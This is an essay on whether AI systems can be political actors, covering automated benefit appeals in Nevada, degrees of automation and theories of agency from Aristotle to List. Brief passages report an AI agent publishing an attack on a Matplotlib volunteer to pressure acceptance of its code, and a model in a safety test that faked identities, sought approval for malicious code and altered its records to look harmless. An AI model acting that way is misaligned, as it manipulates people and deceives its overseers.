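# Whether AI Can Be a Political Actor, and How Human Authority over Automated Decisions Should Be Kept

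## What political action, authority and automated decisions are

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare, and sometimes to make, decisions that bind the people they govern. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether an AI system could be a political actor, meaning someone or something that takes part in making, contesting or enforcing a community's binding decisions, and that others treat as doing so. Some scholars think it could, and others think the idea is confused. They also disagree about how people can keep authority over what machines decide. Both disputes depend on a few terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech, and an ordinary case about unemployment benefit can show how they differ.

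In early 2026, Nevada was about to start using a Google-run AI tool in unemployment benefit appeals. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes the procedure. A state employee called a referee holds a hearing at which all sides give evidence. The tool then reviews the record and the relevant state law and drafts a ruling. This can take as little as five minutes, while a person might need ten minutes to several hours. The referee checks the draft, which can take another 10 to 30 minutes, and signs it. Under the 2024 plan described in Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, a referee who disagrees with the draft rewrites it, and the agency looks into the discrepancy. Claimants cannot refuse the use of the tool.

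Suppose the tool drafts a refusal, the referee signs it, and the claimant asks who decided. She may want to know what caused the refusal. Nevada's contract with Google requires that state workers judge nine in ten of the tool's rulings correct, so a tool that only just met the contract would get one appeal in ten wrong. If the referee signed those rulings without reading them, the tool's error would cause the outcome. But many other things could cause the same outcome, including a power cut that wiped half her file.

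In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher List (2021) defines an agent as something that has states representing how things are, has states encoding how it would like things to be, and can act on its surroundings on the basis of both. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to get it meets all three conditions. On List's account, so do firms, courts and states, because social scientists cannot make sense of what those bodies do without crediting them with goals. A volcano causes things to happen but is not an agent, because physics explains it better than goals would. List counts some AI systems as agents too, but allows that systems with little autonomy may be better viewed as advanced tools. Software that drafts one kind of document whenever a file arrives looks like such a tool. The three conditions are fairly easy to meet, and an agent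 in this sense need not be a moral agent, which must meet more demanding ones.

Authority is the right to make decisions that bind others, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* separates it from political power. A hacker who got into the agency's records could stop the claimant's payments, and would have power over her but no authority. The referee has authority even when the computers are down. Philosophers also distinguish authority that people merely accept from legitimate authority, which is exercised rightfully as well as effectively. They disagree about what the right consists of, and the encyclopedia lists a liberty to issue and enforce directives, a power to impose duties, and a right to rule. The differences matter more when machines are involved. Software that stops a payment is already enforcing a directive, but it is much less obvious whether its output could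 put the claimant under a duty, such as a duty to repay money.

Answerability is a person's duty and ability to give reasons for a decision to those it affects. The referee who signed the ruling has the duty, but whether they have the ability depends on what happened during those 10 to 30 minutes. In trials on old appeals, the Nevada tool sometimes cited the wrong state law and missed some of the documents. The agency's director says his staff have fixed these faults. A referee who signed such a ruling without reading it would be unable to give the claimant the reasons they were owed. The director also pointed out that these rulings could end up in court. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for blame.

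### Effects, action and standing

The claim that AI is a political force also needs care. It can mean that AI has political effects, that it acts politically, or that it has political standing, meaning a recognised claim to be heard or counted in a community's decisions. People often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported the others.

An AI system, like a flood, could have large political effects, such as ending a career or changing a budget, without taking part in politics. The floods around Valencia on 29 October 2024 killed 229 people, and *Spain regional chief resigns over Valencia flood response* (Connor, 2025) describes the year of protest that ended with the resignation of the region's president. The anger was directed at people, particularly over phone alerts that went out more than 12 hours after the national weather agency had issued its highest warning.

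Software that a lobby uses comes closer to participation. In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality in Southern California voted 7–5 against a rule that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, more than 20,000 messages opposing the rule had arrived through CiviClick, a company that sells an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. The regulator's staff wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders, and three of the five who replied knew nothing about the letters. How much of the work AI did is unclear, and the board was under other pressure, including a federal prosecutor's threat of a legal challenge. Still, software did part of a lobbyist's job in contesting a binding decision. It had no standing to do so, and the letters carried weight only because they looked like letters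 from residents. IE University, in a text on AI and democratic citizenship, defines political agency as the capacity to influence collective decisions and hold power accountable, and CiviClick's platform had at most the capacity to influence.

The lobby can naturally be described as the actor and the software as its tool. That description is harder to apply to an episode of February 2026, which the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). A volunteer who maintains Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, had rejected code that an AI agent submitted. The agent then wrote and published an attack on the volunteer, apparently to shame the project into accepting the code. A software project is a very small political community, but it has rules and binding decisions, and here a machine contested one of those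 decisions. The account comes from the person attacked, and a person may have been steering the agent, since nobody knew who owned it.

Standing does not depend on action either, since a citizen who goes years without voting or writing to anyone still has it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines the opposite case, an AI called Emma with a mind much like an ordinary adult's. Laws and economic arrangements govern her life, but she cannot vote, own property or make contracts, and the company that built her does not let her form political opinions in case they annoy customers. If Emma existed, she would have a citizen's interests but no say. It is disputed whether any machine could have such interests, and *AI and Political Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, treats rights for AI as a contested possibility.

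### Degrees of automation

An automated decision is one whose outcome a machine wholly or largely determines. Engineers have graded degrees of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment to the levels that regulators now use for self-driving cars.

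For public decisions a coarser scale will do:

- The machine advises. It drafts a refusal, and nothing happens until the referee signs.
- The machine decides unless a person objects. The refusal goes out on Friday if the referee has not stopped it by then.
- The machine decides alone. The first human being to look at the case is whoever hears the claimant's complaint.
- The machine acts over a long task. The agency tells it to clear the backlog, and it picks which files to open, whom to ask for more evidence and when it has enough, so that each ruling comes at the end of a string of smaller choices.

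Officially, Nevada's tool only advises. State senator Skip Daly doubted it would stay that way: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." If a referee signs everything the tool produces, the tool is in effect making the decisions, even though no rule has changed.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades AI systems by what is left for the user to do. In its example, a user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An *operator* plans and does the research, while the system suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. A *collaborator* divides the work with the system and can take over its share at any time. A *consultant* comments on the system's plan and can pause it, but may have no way to take control. An *approver* is consulted only when the system needs permission for something risky,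 and an *observer* can only watch. The model and its tools are the same in all five cases, so the scheme is useful for showing that developers, not the technology, determine how much a machine decides and are responsible for that choice.

The long task, the newest of the four, is done by an AI agent. Today's AI agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. On its own, the model has no memory and can only return an output to a prompt (Lazar and Cuéllar, 2025, *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*). Engineers therefore surround it with software that feeds it instructions and files, runs the commands it writes, and stores its notes and plans. The model receives the goal and a record of everything so far, and writes a command. The software runs the command and adds the result to the record. The model then takes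 in the longer record and writes the next command, and this loop repeats until the task is done or something stops it.

An agent makes a choice at every step of its loop, even if the choice is only which document to skip. Suppose it works through 1,000 appeals at 40 steps each. A referee who reads every ruling will read 1,000 texts, while the agent will have made 40,000 choices.

Another option is for a person to approve each step. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks for this by default, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that users who must keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The very longest stretches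 of unattended work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between the autumn of 2025 and January 2026, though the median stretch was still about 45 seconds. Among customers who build their own products on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. The company suggests that the share is lower on complex tasks partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the steps add up. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often (in 9% of turns, against 5% for beginners), which Anthropic takes as a sign that they have switched from approving to watching. That is plausible for programmers looking at their own code, but it is less clear that an official with a queue of other people's cases would watch as closely.

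The unseen steps are not always trivial. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, cites a report by Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests new models for dangerous abilities. During a cyber-security test, an unreleased Anthropic model created several fake identities, tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The testers had given it a goal but had not programmed those steps.

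### Whether AI systems are agents at all

Engineers call such a system an agent, but they mean little by the word. Lazar and Cuéllar use it in the textbook sense, for anything that pursues a goal in an environment it perceives, and note that philosophers and lawyers still disagree about whether it fits. Anthropic counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions as an agent. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) objects to such loose usage. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) avoid a yes-or-no answer and describe each system by its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

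Fourie describes a philosophical dispute about what agency requires. On the standard view, an agent must have mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that cause intentional action. Functionalists consider only what a system can do. Floridi and Sanders, for instance, look for interaction with an environment and the ability to change state without an outside prompt and to change the rules governing those changes. Enactivists tie agency to the organisation of living things. For them, an agent sets its own boundary with its surroundings, has norms that come from its need to keep existing, and actively regulates how it interacts with those surroundings. Barandiaran and Almendros applied these conditions to large language models in 2025 and concluded that the models are not agents.

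Fourie leaves this open and offers a typology that sorts agency into eight kinds along three dimensions: moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human.

| Kind of agency | Example | Status, according to Fourie |
|---|---|---|
| Moral, individual, human | An adult human being | Conventional |
| Legal, individual, human | An adult who signs contracts and answers for crimes | Conventional |
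| Legal, collective, non-human | A company or a state | Conventional |
| Moral, collective, human | A nation that bears guilt for its past | Contested |
| Legal, collective, human | Joint authors who are liable for a libel | Contested |
| Moral, collective, non-human | A company that is morally to blame | Contested |
| Legal, individual, non-human | An animal, perhaps an AI system | Controversial |
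| Moral, individual, non-human | An AI system with moral duties | Controversial |

AI systems appear only in the last two rows. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any of them meets the standard for moral agency, but considers legal agency a more open question. A legal person is any entity that can hold legal rights and duties in its own name, such as a newborn baby or a company. A legal agent can also create rights and duties through its actions, which a baby cannot. Fourie suggests that lawmakers might one day recognise very capable AI systems as legal agents, but only in addition to holding their developers and owners responsible.

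This typology is attractive because lawyers could discuss it without first agreeing on whether machines have minds. But it gives no test for whether a particular system belongs in a row, and it has no row for political agency. This omission matters because companies sue and sign contracts everywhere but do not vote. The word "individual" also implies more than it seems to. *Artificial Persons* (2026) points out that "one person, one vote" assumes that persons are separate and easy to count. If an AI system can copy itself at will and merge with its copies, there may be no definite number of individuals to count.

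Can an AI system be a political actor, and would states, courts and citizens treat it as one? If machines make more and more decisions, how can authority over those decisions stay with people who can be named and held to account? Some writers hold that only human beings can act politically, whatever effects machines have. Others think AI is becoming a political actor or already is one. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that some systems qualify because they pool information from whole populations, as electorates and companies do, produce decisions with no person directing each step, and become so embedded in institutions that they are hard to remove. A third group is less concerned with what the machine is and insists that a named person answer for every decision it makes. A fourth believes that people may rightly hand some authority to machines. These views overlap, since someone can deny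 that software will ever be a political actor and still be content to let it decide benefit appeals.

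## The view that only human beings can act politically

The oldest argument that only human beings can act politically starts from speech. In the *Politics* (fourth century BC), Aristotle notes that many animals use their voices to signal pleasure and pain, but only people have speech, with which they can set out what is useful or harmful, and therefore what is just or unjust. A dog can yelp when someone kicks it, but it cannot complain that the kick was unfair. Aristotle therefore calls people more political than bees, which live and work together but do not dispute how the hive shares its honey.

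In the translation published as *Aristotle's Politics*, a household or a city comes from "community in these things", meaning a shared perception of good and bad, just and unjust. Aristotle therefore requires two abilities, talking about justice and perceiving it with others. Until recently there was little reason to separate them, because every creature that had the first also had the second. Language models can now talk about justice, so anyone who wants to keep machines out of politics has to explain what else political action requires.

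### Arendt's account of action

The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1958) gave the fullest modern account of this view in *The Human Condition*. On her reading, the Greeks called only action and speech political. They excluded living in company, which animals also do, and whatever people do merely because it is necessary or useful.

Arendt divides human activity into labour, work and action. Labour, such as cooking, keeps people alive and must be constantly repeated. Work makes things that last, such as a table or a courthouse. Action goes on directly between people, as when workers call a strike or delegates found a state, so unlike labour and work, it can't be done alone.

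Hannah Arendt argues that action depends on plurality, meaning that people are equal enough to understand one another but different enough to need to explain themselves. If they were "endlessly reproducible repetitions of the same model", she writes, and just as predictable, action would be a needless luxury. Action also depends on natality, the fact that each birth brings a new person who can start something nobody expected. To act is to make such a start among equals, who can join in, refuse or start something of their own.

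Arendt also distinguishes who people are, which they show when they act, from what they are. Describing someone as a stubborn nurse with a gift for languages only lists qualities that other people share. What this particular nurse says and does shows who she is, and others usually see it better than she does. Arendt wrote that action without speech would leave "performing robots" in place of acting people, because a deed without words has no identifiable doer.

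Because everyone else can act too, nobody can foresee how an action will turn out, and nobody can undo it. Arendt offers two remedies. Promises make a few things about the future dependable, and forgiveness releases people from the consequences of what they did unknowingly. Both need other people. A promise made only to oneself does not bind, and nobody can forgive themselves, because people forgive a deed for the sake of the person who did it. She adds that people cannot forgive what they cannot punish.

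### Why a language model falls short

*Can and Should Language Models Act Politically?*, by the Frankfurt theologian Ohly (2024), applies these conditions to language models and concludes that they cannot act. One of his reasons is that a model cannot share an opinion. People form a common opinion together, and anyone who decides to join it already shares it when they decide. He observes that ChatGPT summarises the opposing positions and endorses none of them. That observation holds less well now, because companies can train chatbots to sound balanced or partisan, and the software agent that attacked the Matplotlib volunteer in 2026 forcefully took a side. Ohly also argues that even a model with firm preferences has reached them by calculation, not negotiation. But an agent can bargain back and forth with a person over many turns, so he still has to show why this does not count as negotiation.

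Ohly also argues that a model cannot begin anything, because whatever it produces is an effect of its training data and its program. One objection is that a human opinion may equally be an effect of genes and upbringing. Ohly replies that people's prior assumptions inform their opinions without determining whom they agree with, and that a child must already be an individual to adapt to its surroundings in its own way. He presents this as a point of logic, not psychology. Someone who thinks that every human choice has sufficient causes will not accept his reply, and will conclude that neither people nor machines begin anything in Ohly's sense.

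Ohly's argument about identity is better. One model talks to many users at once and develops a different profile with each, and none of these profiles is the model. Ohly says the model therefore differs from itself and not from others. A list of properties also describes each profile completely, so there is a "what" but no "who". Arendt used her phrase about endless repetitions of the same model to imagine what people are not, but it describes software rather well. Such repetition also complicates promising, because if an agent gives its word and its operator then starts ten copies, it is unclear which of them has to keep it. On Ohly's account, putting two models in conversation does not help, since the processing is the same whether a model addresses another model or itself, and only a human observer sees two speakers. The argument would be weaker against an agent that ran for years as a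 single copy with its own memory. Companies could build one, so the argument may be more about how they run models today than about what machines are.

Ohly thinks machines can take over the space for political action even though they cannot act in it. Suppose software forecasts how citizens will feel about their representatives in eight months so accurately that the state stops holding elections. The only evidence for giving the software this role would be its past accuracy. The state would also have to enforce the forecast against citizens who want something else today. Ohly says such a government no longer acts but produces, like someone following an instruction manual. He sees a similar danger in offices that use ChatGPT both to reject applications and to process appeals, because the citizen never gets to argue with anyone.

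Ohly does not treat every step of government as political. He thinks people should negotiate how to share out tax money, but he does not count working out what each household owes as action. By this reasoning, the hearing is the most important part of the Nevada procedure, because the claimant can argue with a person there. He would probably want the referee to write the ruling as well.

### Agency as being held to account

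In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle use evidence from sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that today's AI systems do not act. Their argument does not depend on Arendt's claims about birth and freedom. They argue that agency is something people ascribe to one another, not a property that a model has more or less of. Some languages require speakers to mark agency in their grammar. In Samoan, for example, the word for a boy who throws a rock can take a different marking from the word for a boy who falls over.

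Timaite and Castelle borrow a scheme that divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise and blame for an action, having a right to do it and having a duty to do it. Flexibility and accountability can belong to different parties. A person out walking controls their steps and is accountable for them, but in a self-driving car the software controls the movement while lawyers argue about who is accountable for it.

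Timaite and Castelle applied this scheme to six definitions of an agent that AI researchers published in the 1990s. They found that all six included control and design, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any part of accountability. They think the omission suits companies, since a firm that convinces the public its product is an agent can shift blame onto the product.

Timaite and Castelle propose that anyone who uses an AI agent ask whether they would blame it when it fails, whether it really answers for what it did or just generates an explanation afterwards, and whether they would give it a gift and expect one in return. The question about gifts matters because, for anthropologists, a gift creates an obligation that both sides remember. In 2025 they thought that blaming a model would have no consequences, because models did not keep learning after training. An agent that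 keeps notes on its mistakes weakens this point, but only a little, because a thermostat also responds to feedback without being answerable for what it does.

This argument does not show that machines can never have agency. If agency depends on whether people hold something to account, then a legislature could create it. Timaite and Castelle accept this, and point out that California has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate within limits. They conclude that AI agents do not have agency yet.

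### AI as the outcome of politics

Dai (2024), a computer scientist at Berkeley, considers a possible argument of that kind in *Beyond Personhood* and then recommends asking a different question. Dai distinguishes two ideas of agency. The mechanistic idea is close to List's definition of an agent, which many AI systems meet. But List and his co-author Philip Pettit hold that an agent is morally responsible only if it also faces a choice between right and wrong, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes.

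Dai doubts that language models have the control that responsibility requires. A model that writes "A is better than B" has not done A, and at most it could answer for single pieces of text, not for the wider patterns of harm that many texts produce together. The first point no longer holds for agents that run the commands they write. Her other objection, which has held up better, is that holding someone responsible requires being able to do something to them, such as impose a penalty, and it is unclear what that would be for a model. Arendt's remark that people cannot forgive what they cannot punish raises the same problem.

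The volitional idea comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. In his view, human agents compare outcomes but also ask what kind of person a choice would make them, as when someone refuses to run away because they do not want to be a coward. Humans also have purposes of their own, whereas a computer calculates the payroll only because somebody uses it for that. If someone else ran the same program tomorrow to calculate pi, the machine would be calculating pi. Taylor calls such purposes derivative, and Dai points out that greater capability does not make them original.

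Anthropic has trained models to revise their own answers using a written list of principles, which looks a bit like asking what kind of agent to be. Dai replies that people wrote the list, but this reply is inadequate because parents and teachers also supply most of a child's principles. Taylor's payroll example suggests a better reply. A grown child's purposes do not change when the parents change their minds, whereas a model's purposes mostly do change when its operator writes new instructions. Engineers could reduce this difference.

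Dai admits that nobody can verify whether a system has original purposes, and she does not insist that Taylor's idea of agency is the correct one. She suggests treating AI as the outcome of a political process, where "political" means a contest between human wills, each of which deserves respect. Her example is asylum cases that went wrong after translation software replaced translators. The applicants need to know who decided to replace the translators and what say applicants could have had in that decision, while knowing whether the software was an agent is of little use to them.

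Dai applies the same approach to training. Companies ask people which of two answers they prefer and turn their combined preferences into a rule for everybody. Voters who lose an election have usually accepted majority rule beforehand, but the people who compare answers have not agreed to any procedure for making rules. Following Rousseau, Dai would like people to take part continuously and commit themselves to the result. She concedes that existing attempts at participation fall well short of this.

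Dai's definition of politics mentions only human wills, so it cannot show that machines lack political wills. But her practical advice does not depend on that definition, because even if some future system were a political actor, a person would have decided to build and use it.

### Fluent machines and the sense of justice

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) find two accounts of personhood in Aristotle. One defines a person as a creature that reasons and uses words, the other as a creature that takes part in a political community. Leibo and his colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, think that machines now clearly meet the first criterion. Whether machines meet the second depends partly on whether human beings decide to recognise them as members.

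Fluent argument therefore meets the speech criterion only if speech means producing sentences. It isn't enough for Aristotle's fuller version, which requires perceiving unfairness, because a chatbot can write a moving complaint about an unfair tax without perceiving any. In 1958, Arendt thought the computers of her day proved only that calculation had never been the highest human capacity. That reply is harder to defend now that machines produce fluent language, because she also held that speech is what makes people political.

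*Artificial Persons* raises a more serious challenge about the sense of justice itself. It builds on the philosopher John Rawls, who made full membership of a society depend on two capacities, a sense of justice and a conception of the good, which is roughly an idea of what is worth pursuing in life. The paper argues that neither capacity requires feelings or consciousness, so a machine with no inner experience could in principle have both and would then be a person with valid claims of its own. Today's systems do not qualify, and the paper argues that future ones are unlikely to unless engineers build in the capacities deliberately. The capacities would also have to last, because Rawls ascribes them to people over a whole life.

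If this is right, any being with a sense of justice meets Aristotle's criterion, and human beings just happen to be the only ones so far. A follower of Taylor could answer that a sense of justice installed by engineers would belong to the engineers. This answer is convincing for a model that drops its principles on request, but would be much less convincing for one that kept them no matter who was using it.

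### Having something to lose

Perhaps the main reason machines cannot act politically is that they have nothing at stake, rather than anything to do with speech or beginnings. Levine, in *the worlds we can lose when intelligence becomes artificial*, argues that a human opinion comes from a creature that can suffer, and so makes a claim on other people's compassion. Even a lie tells listeners something about the person who told it, but with a language model, people have only the words to attend to.

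The capacity to suffer explains well why people listen to one another, but it does not distinguish those who can act politically from those who cannot, since pigs can suffer and do not act politically. Aristotle made this point when he distinguished speech from voice, which animals use to express pain. The capacity to suffer seems to matter more for political standing than for political action.

Mortality matters even less to the argument of Arendt, who says that natality may be the central category of political thought. She does notice that Homer's immortal gods act only in relation to human beings, ruling them or taking sides in their quarrels, and that the poets record no glorious deeds of gods among themselves. But Ohly reports that critics have long complained that she separates political freedom from the needs of vulnerable people with bodies. They have a point even on her own terms,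 because a promise is worth more from somebody who will suffer for breaking it, and the same is true of an apology.

### Who else the criteria would exclude

Newborn babies and some adults with severe brain damage cannot argue about justice. Timaite and Castelle cite a warning that definitions of agency modelled on the adult mind leave out children. Arendt's definition looks even narrower in practice, because she says that most people have not lived in the political realm, including slaves and foreigners in antiquity and the "jobholder or businessman" of her own time.

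She replies that all of them are capable of action, whether or not anyone lets them act. Ohly similarly says that owners treated slaves as talking tools, but could do so only by ignoring that the slaves already belonged among other people. This reply covers the slave and probably the baby, who will grow up. It does not clearly cover an adult who will never speak or understand speech. To include that person, a defender of the view has to say that being born human is enough, which makes species membership the criterion instead of speech and action. The defender could give up less by saying that such a person has full political standing without being a political actor, and that others must speak on their behalf. But the defender would then have to allow that a machine might have standing too, if it turned out to have interests.

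States and companies pose a different problem for this view, since they are not born and have no feelings, yet they declare war and lobby parliaments. Arendt answers that a political body can act because its members have bound themselves to one another by promises, for an agreed purpose, even though they do not share a single will. The state's action is therefore still the action of people, and others can ask those people what they promised. She could say much the same about a company whose officers make its decisions, but it would be harder to say about one whose officers only sign what software has already decided.

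## The view that AI is, or could become, a political actor

A company whose officers sign whatever its software decides still hires people, lobbies ministers and goes to court, and everyone who deals with it treats it as an actor. Some writers conclude that software can be an actor too, arguing from how institutions behave around AI, from what states and companies already are, or from a definition of action so broad that it covers anything that changes what people do. Even if one of these arguments succeeds, it does not show that a machine should have a vote or any other right, because that depends on who belongs in a democracy and on what people would gain by giving machines a place in the law.

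### Actors that institutions have to reckon with

*The Digital Gorilla*, published in February 2026, proposes a test for being an actor that does not depend on having a mind. Under this test, an entity is an actor if others must organise their behaviour around it, must treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. For example, when fraud-detection software flags a payment and the bank freezes the account, the customer has to respond to the software's decision much as she would to a bank manager's.

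The Nevada appeals tool probably meets the first two conditions, since referees work from its drafts and must accept or rewrite each one. It fails the third as long as referees can easily reject a draft. If the agency required three forms and a meeting for every rejection, the same software would come much closer to being an actor. The test result therefore depends at least as much on how an institution arranges its work as on the software.

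The paper defends its test by comparing AI with companies. Judges began treating companies as actors because people were already bargaining with them, regulating them and being constrained by them, not because judges had concluded that companies had souls. The law responded by letting companies own assets, make contracts and appear in court in their own name. The paper argues that institutions already behave towards some AI systems as they once did towards companies, though it does not call for AI to become a legal person. The political theorist David Runciman provided an earlier basis for this comparison in *The Handover* (2023), which treats states and corporations as artificial decision-makers that people built long before computers.

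One problem is that the test is too broad. Drivers organise their behaviour around traffic lights, treat a red light as a decision and cannot easily override it, yet nobody thinks traffic lights are political actors. The paper can reply that actors must also pool information, be hard to remove, have value judgements built into them and work in ways that even their designers cannot fully explain. A traffic light lacks most of these qualities. But the last quality is a strange one to include, because a credit-scoring model would have just as much power over borrowers if researchers learned to explain exactly how it reached its results.

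The comparison with companies also fails on the most important point. Treating a company as an actor is useful because its board can apologise, change the rules or dismiss a manager. *The Digital Gorilla* acknowledges that AI systems can do none of this, and that any legitimacy they have comes from the people and institutions that rely on them. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled, and the algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools. Although the algorithm met the paper's test fairly well, only the government could correct the results, which it did after a public outcry by dropping the algorithm and going back to teachers' assessments.

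The paper proposes containing AI roughly as the American constitution contains government, by having people, the state, companies and AI check one another. Its local proposals include letting a community refuse an AI system after studying its likely effects, and having a system's authority to decide expire unless renewed. Its central proposals include oversight bodies that can compel disclosure, publicly owned AI, and a ban on AI in decisions that need human judgement, perhaps including criminal sentencing and asylum.

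Someone who thinks AI is merely a tool could support every one of these measures. The idea of a balance adds something only if AI should also have checks on the other three actors. The paper's examples of such checks include outpacing regulation, manipulating people's choices and undermining the state with misinformation. James Madison wanted Congress to be able to resist the president because each had a rightful share of power. The paper gives no reason to think that AI has a rightful share, so its proposal amounts to having the other three actors jointly control AI.

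Łukomski (2026), in *Joycean Machines Democracy*, extends the functional view from decisions to public debate. Because AI systems now mediate political communication between citizens, Łukomski argues, political science needs a new definition of a political actor. Łukomski acknowledges, however, that every new actor raises the question of how to hold it accountable when it breaks the rules.

### States and companies as non-human agents

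List makes the stronger claim that companies and states really are agents, not just that it is convenient to treat them as agents. He reasons that because social scientists need goals to explain what these bodies do, people have provisional grounds for thinking the goals are real, just as they believe in gravity because physics cannot do without it. This doesn't make every group an agent. Nobody needs to assume that the pedestrians on a street share a goal, and when workers go on strike, List thinks the agents are still the individual workers.

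List and Pettit also argue that a group's decisions can differ from what its members think. Suppose three people decide a benefit appeal together, and the claimant qualifies only if she lost her job through no fault of her own, is able to work and is looking for work.

| | Not at fault? | Able to work? | Looking for work? | Should she get the benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
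| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on each condition and then applies the law, it grants the benefit, although all three members think she should not get it. If it votes directly on the benefit, it refuses, which contradicts the majority view on each of the three conditions. List and Pettit proved more generally that a group may be unable to stay consistent if it settles every question by a separate vote. To stay consistent, a group must sometimes hold a view that few or none of its members hold, so it makes some sense to call that view the group's own.

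List suggests that a company is a kind of AI system that runs on people instead of chips. In his view, agency can run on biological, electronic or social hardware, so what a system is made of does not rule it out as an agent. Applied to politics, the argument would be that states are clearly political actors but are not human beings, so a political actor need not be human.

The comparison between AI systems and states is weak because states are made up of human beings. List, summarising his work with Pettit in *Group agency and social ontology*, says that group agency has "individualistic" foundations. A company's actions depend entirely on what its people do, whereas an AI system's designers and operators only influence what it does. List infers that AI systems can become even more autonomous than companies. But for anyone worried about political authority, this is a reason to treat AI systems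 differently from human organisations. Citizens who object to a war can vote out ministers, persuade officials to resign or stand for office themselves, because a state can act only through people, and people can refuse. An AI system might not need anyone's cooperation once it was running.

List thinks that an important public role requires more than agency. He wants powerful organisations and AI systems to be what Pettit calls "conversable", meaning that people can challenge their actions with moral reasons and get reasons back. In 2021 he did not claim that any AI system was conversable. Language models can now produce fluent reasons for almost anything, but List's standard also requires a system to act on its moral judgements, which is much harder to check. A reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, argues that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous given the technical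 difficulties, and that an AI system's quality can be checked in other ways.

The premise about groups is also open to dispute. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) asks whether groups really exist and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's evolutionary account of how individuals coordinate their intentions. If coordination between individuals could explain everything companies and states do, there would be no non-human agents for AI to resemble.

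In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) argue that agency has several dimensions and comes in degrees. They count some AI systems as social agents because these systems respond to social norms and affect human relationships, but they do not give them the moral standing of an adult. One of their examples is software Google announced in 2023 that would attend a video meeting for the user, deliver the user's talking points and take notes.

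If every member of a town council sent such software, the meeting could have speeches and minutes with nobody present. The software would do some of what councillors do, but it would present other people's positions, and voters could not remove it from office. A theory of degrees describes this case well but is less helpful in deciding who may vote, because someone either has a vote or does not.

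### Counting everything that makes a difference

In *Reassembling the Social* (2005), the French sociologist Bruno Latour defines an actor much more broadly, as anything that makes a difference to a state of affairs. One of his best-known examples is the speed bump, which slows drivers who ignore a sign and so does part of a police officer's job. Latour thought that action is spread across networks of people and things, so a bump can contribute to slowing a car, along with the driver and the council that ordered the bump, without having intentions.

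On this definition AI is an actor, but so is the paper form that a benefit claimant fills in. Critics therefore find the definition too wide. Calling both the form and the software actors does not by itself explain what changed when an agency replaced one with the other. *The Digital Gorilla* cites Latour's approach but uses a narrower definition that excludes markets, media and cultures, because they are not organised entities to which anyone can trace a particular decision.

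The sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley objected in 1992 that things cannot speak, so scientists and engineers end up explaining what those things did. A language model can produce an account of itself, but that account may be wrong, and the people best placed to correct it usually work for the company that sells the model.

Kwapińska (2022), in *Technological Evolution and the Political Agency of Artificial Intelligence*, reads the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler as holding that technology can shape people deeply without being an actor. Stiegler thought that human beings and their tools have always developed together, and that people become independent by taking up what they depend on and making something new of it. On his account, AI has influence but no agency because it cannot become independent in this way. It calculates but does not desire anything, and it passes on knowledge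 without being changed by dialogue.

Kwapińska prefers an approach based on the German philosopher Friedrich Schelling, who held that agency has its source in nature as a whole. On this view, technology could develop partly independently of human beings, but designers would remain legally responsible. This may be a good way to think about how technology evolves, but it gives a legislature little help in deciding which systems have agency. Stiegler's distinction is easier to use, although his reasons for classifying AI as he does depend on a theory of desire that many engineers would not accept.

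### What joining the demos would require

Something can clearly be a political actor and still may have no right to take part in a community's decisions. France, for example, influences German politics but has no vote in German elections. The people entitled to take part in a democracy's decisions are called its demos, and there are two main theories of who belongs to it. The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say, while the all-subjected principle holds that everyone whom a decision binds should have one. If a city near a border builds a runway, families across the border who are kept awake by the planes have a claim under the first principle but not under the second.

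Political theorists who have applied the all-affected and all-subjected principles to AI argue that neither is enough by itself. Each principle describes a relation between a decision and whatever it affects or binds, but a decision can affect almost anything. For example, a ban on diesel engines affects the engines themselves. The all-affected principle therefore needs an account of political patiency, which means having interests that deserve political concern. The all-subjected principle needs an account of political agency, which is the capacity for deliberate political action or judgement.

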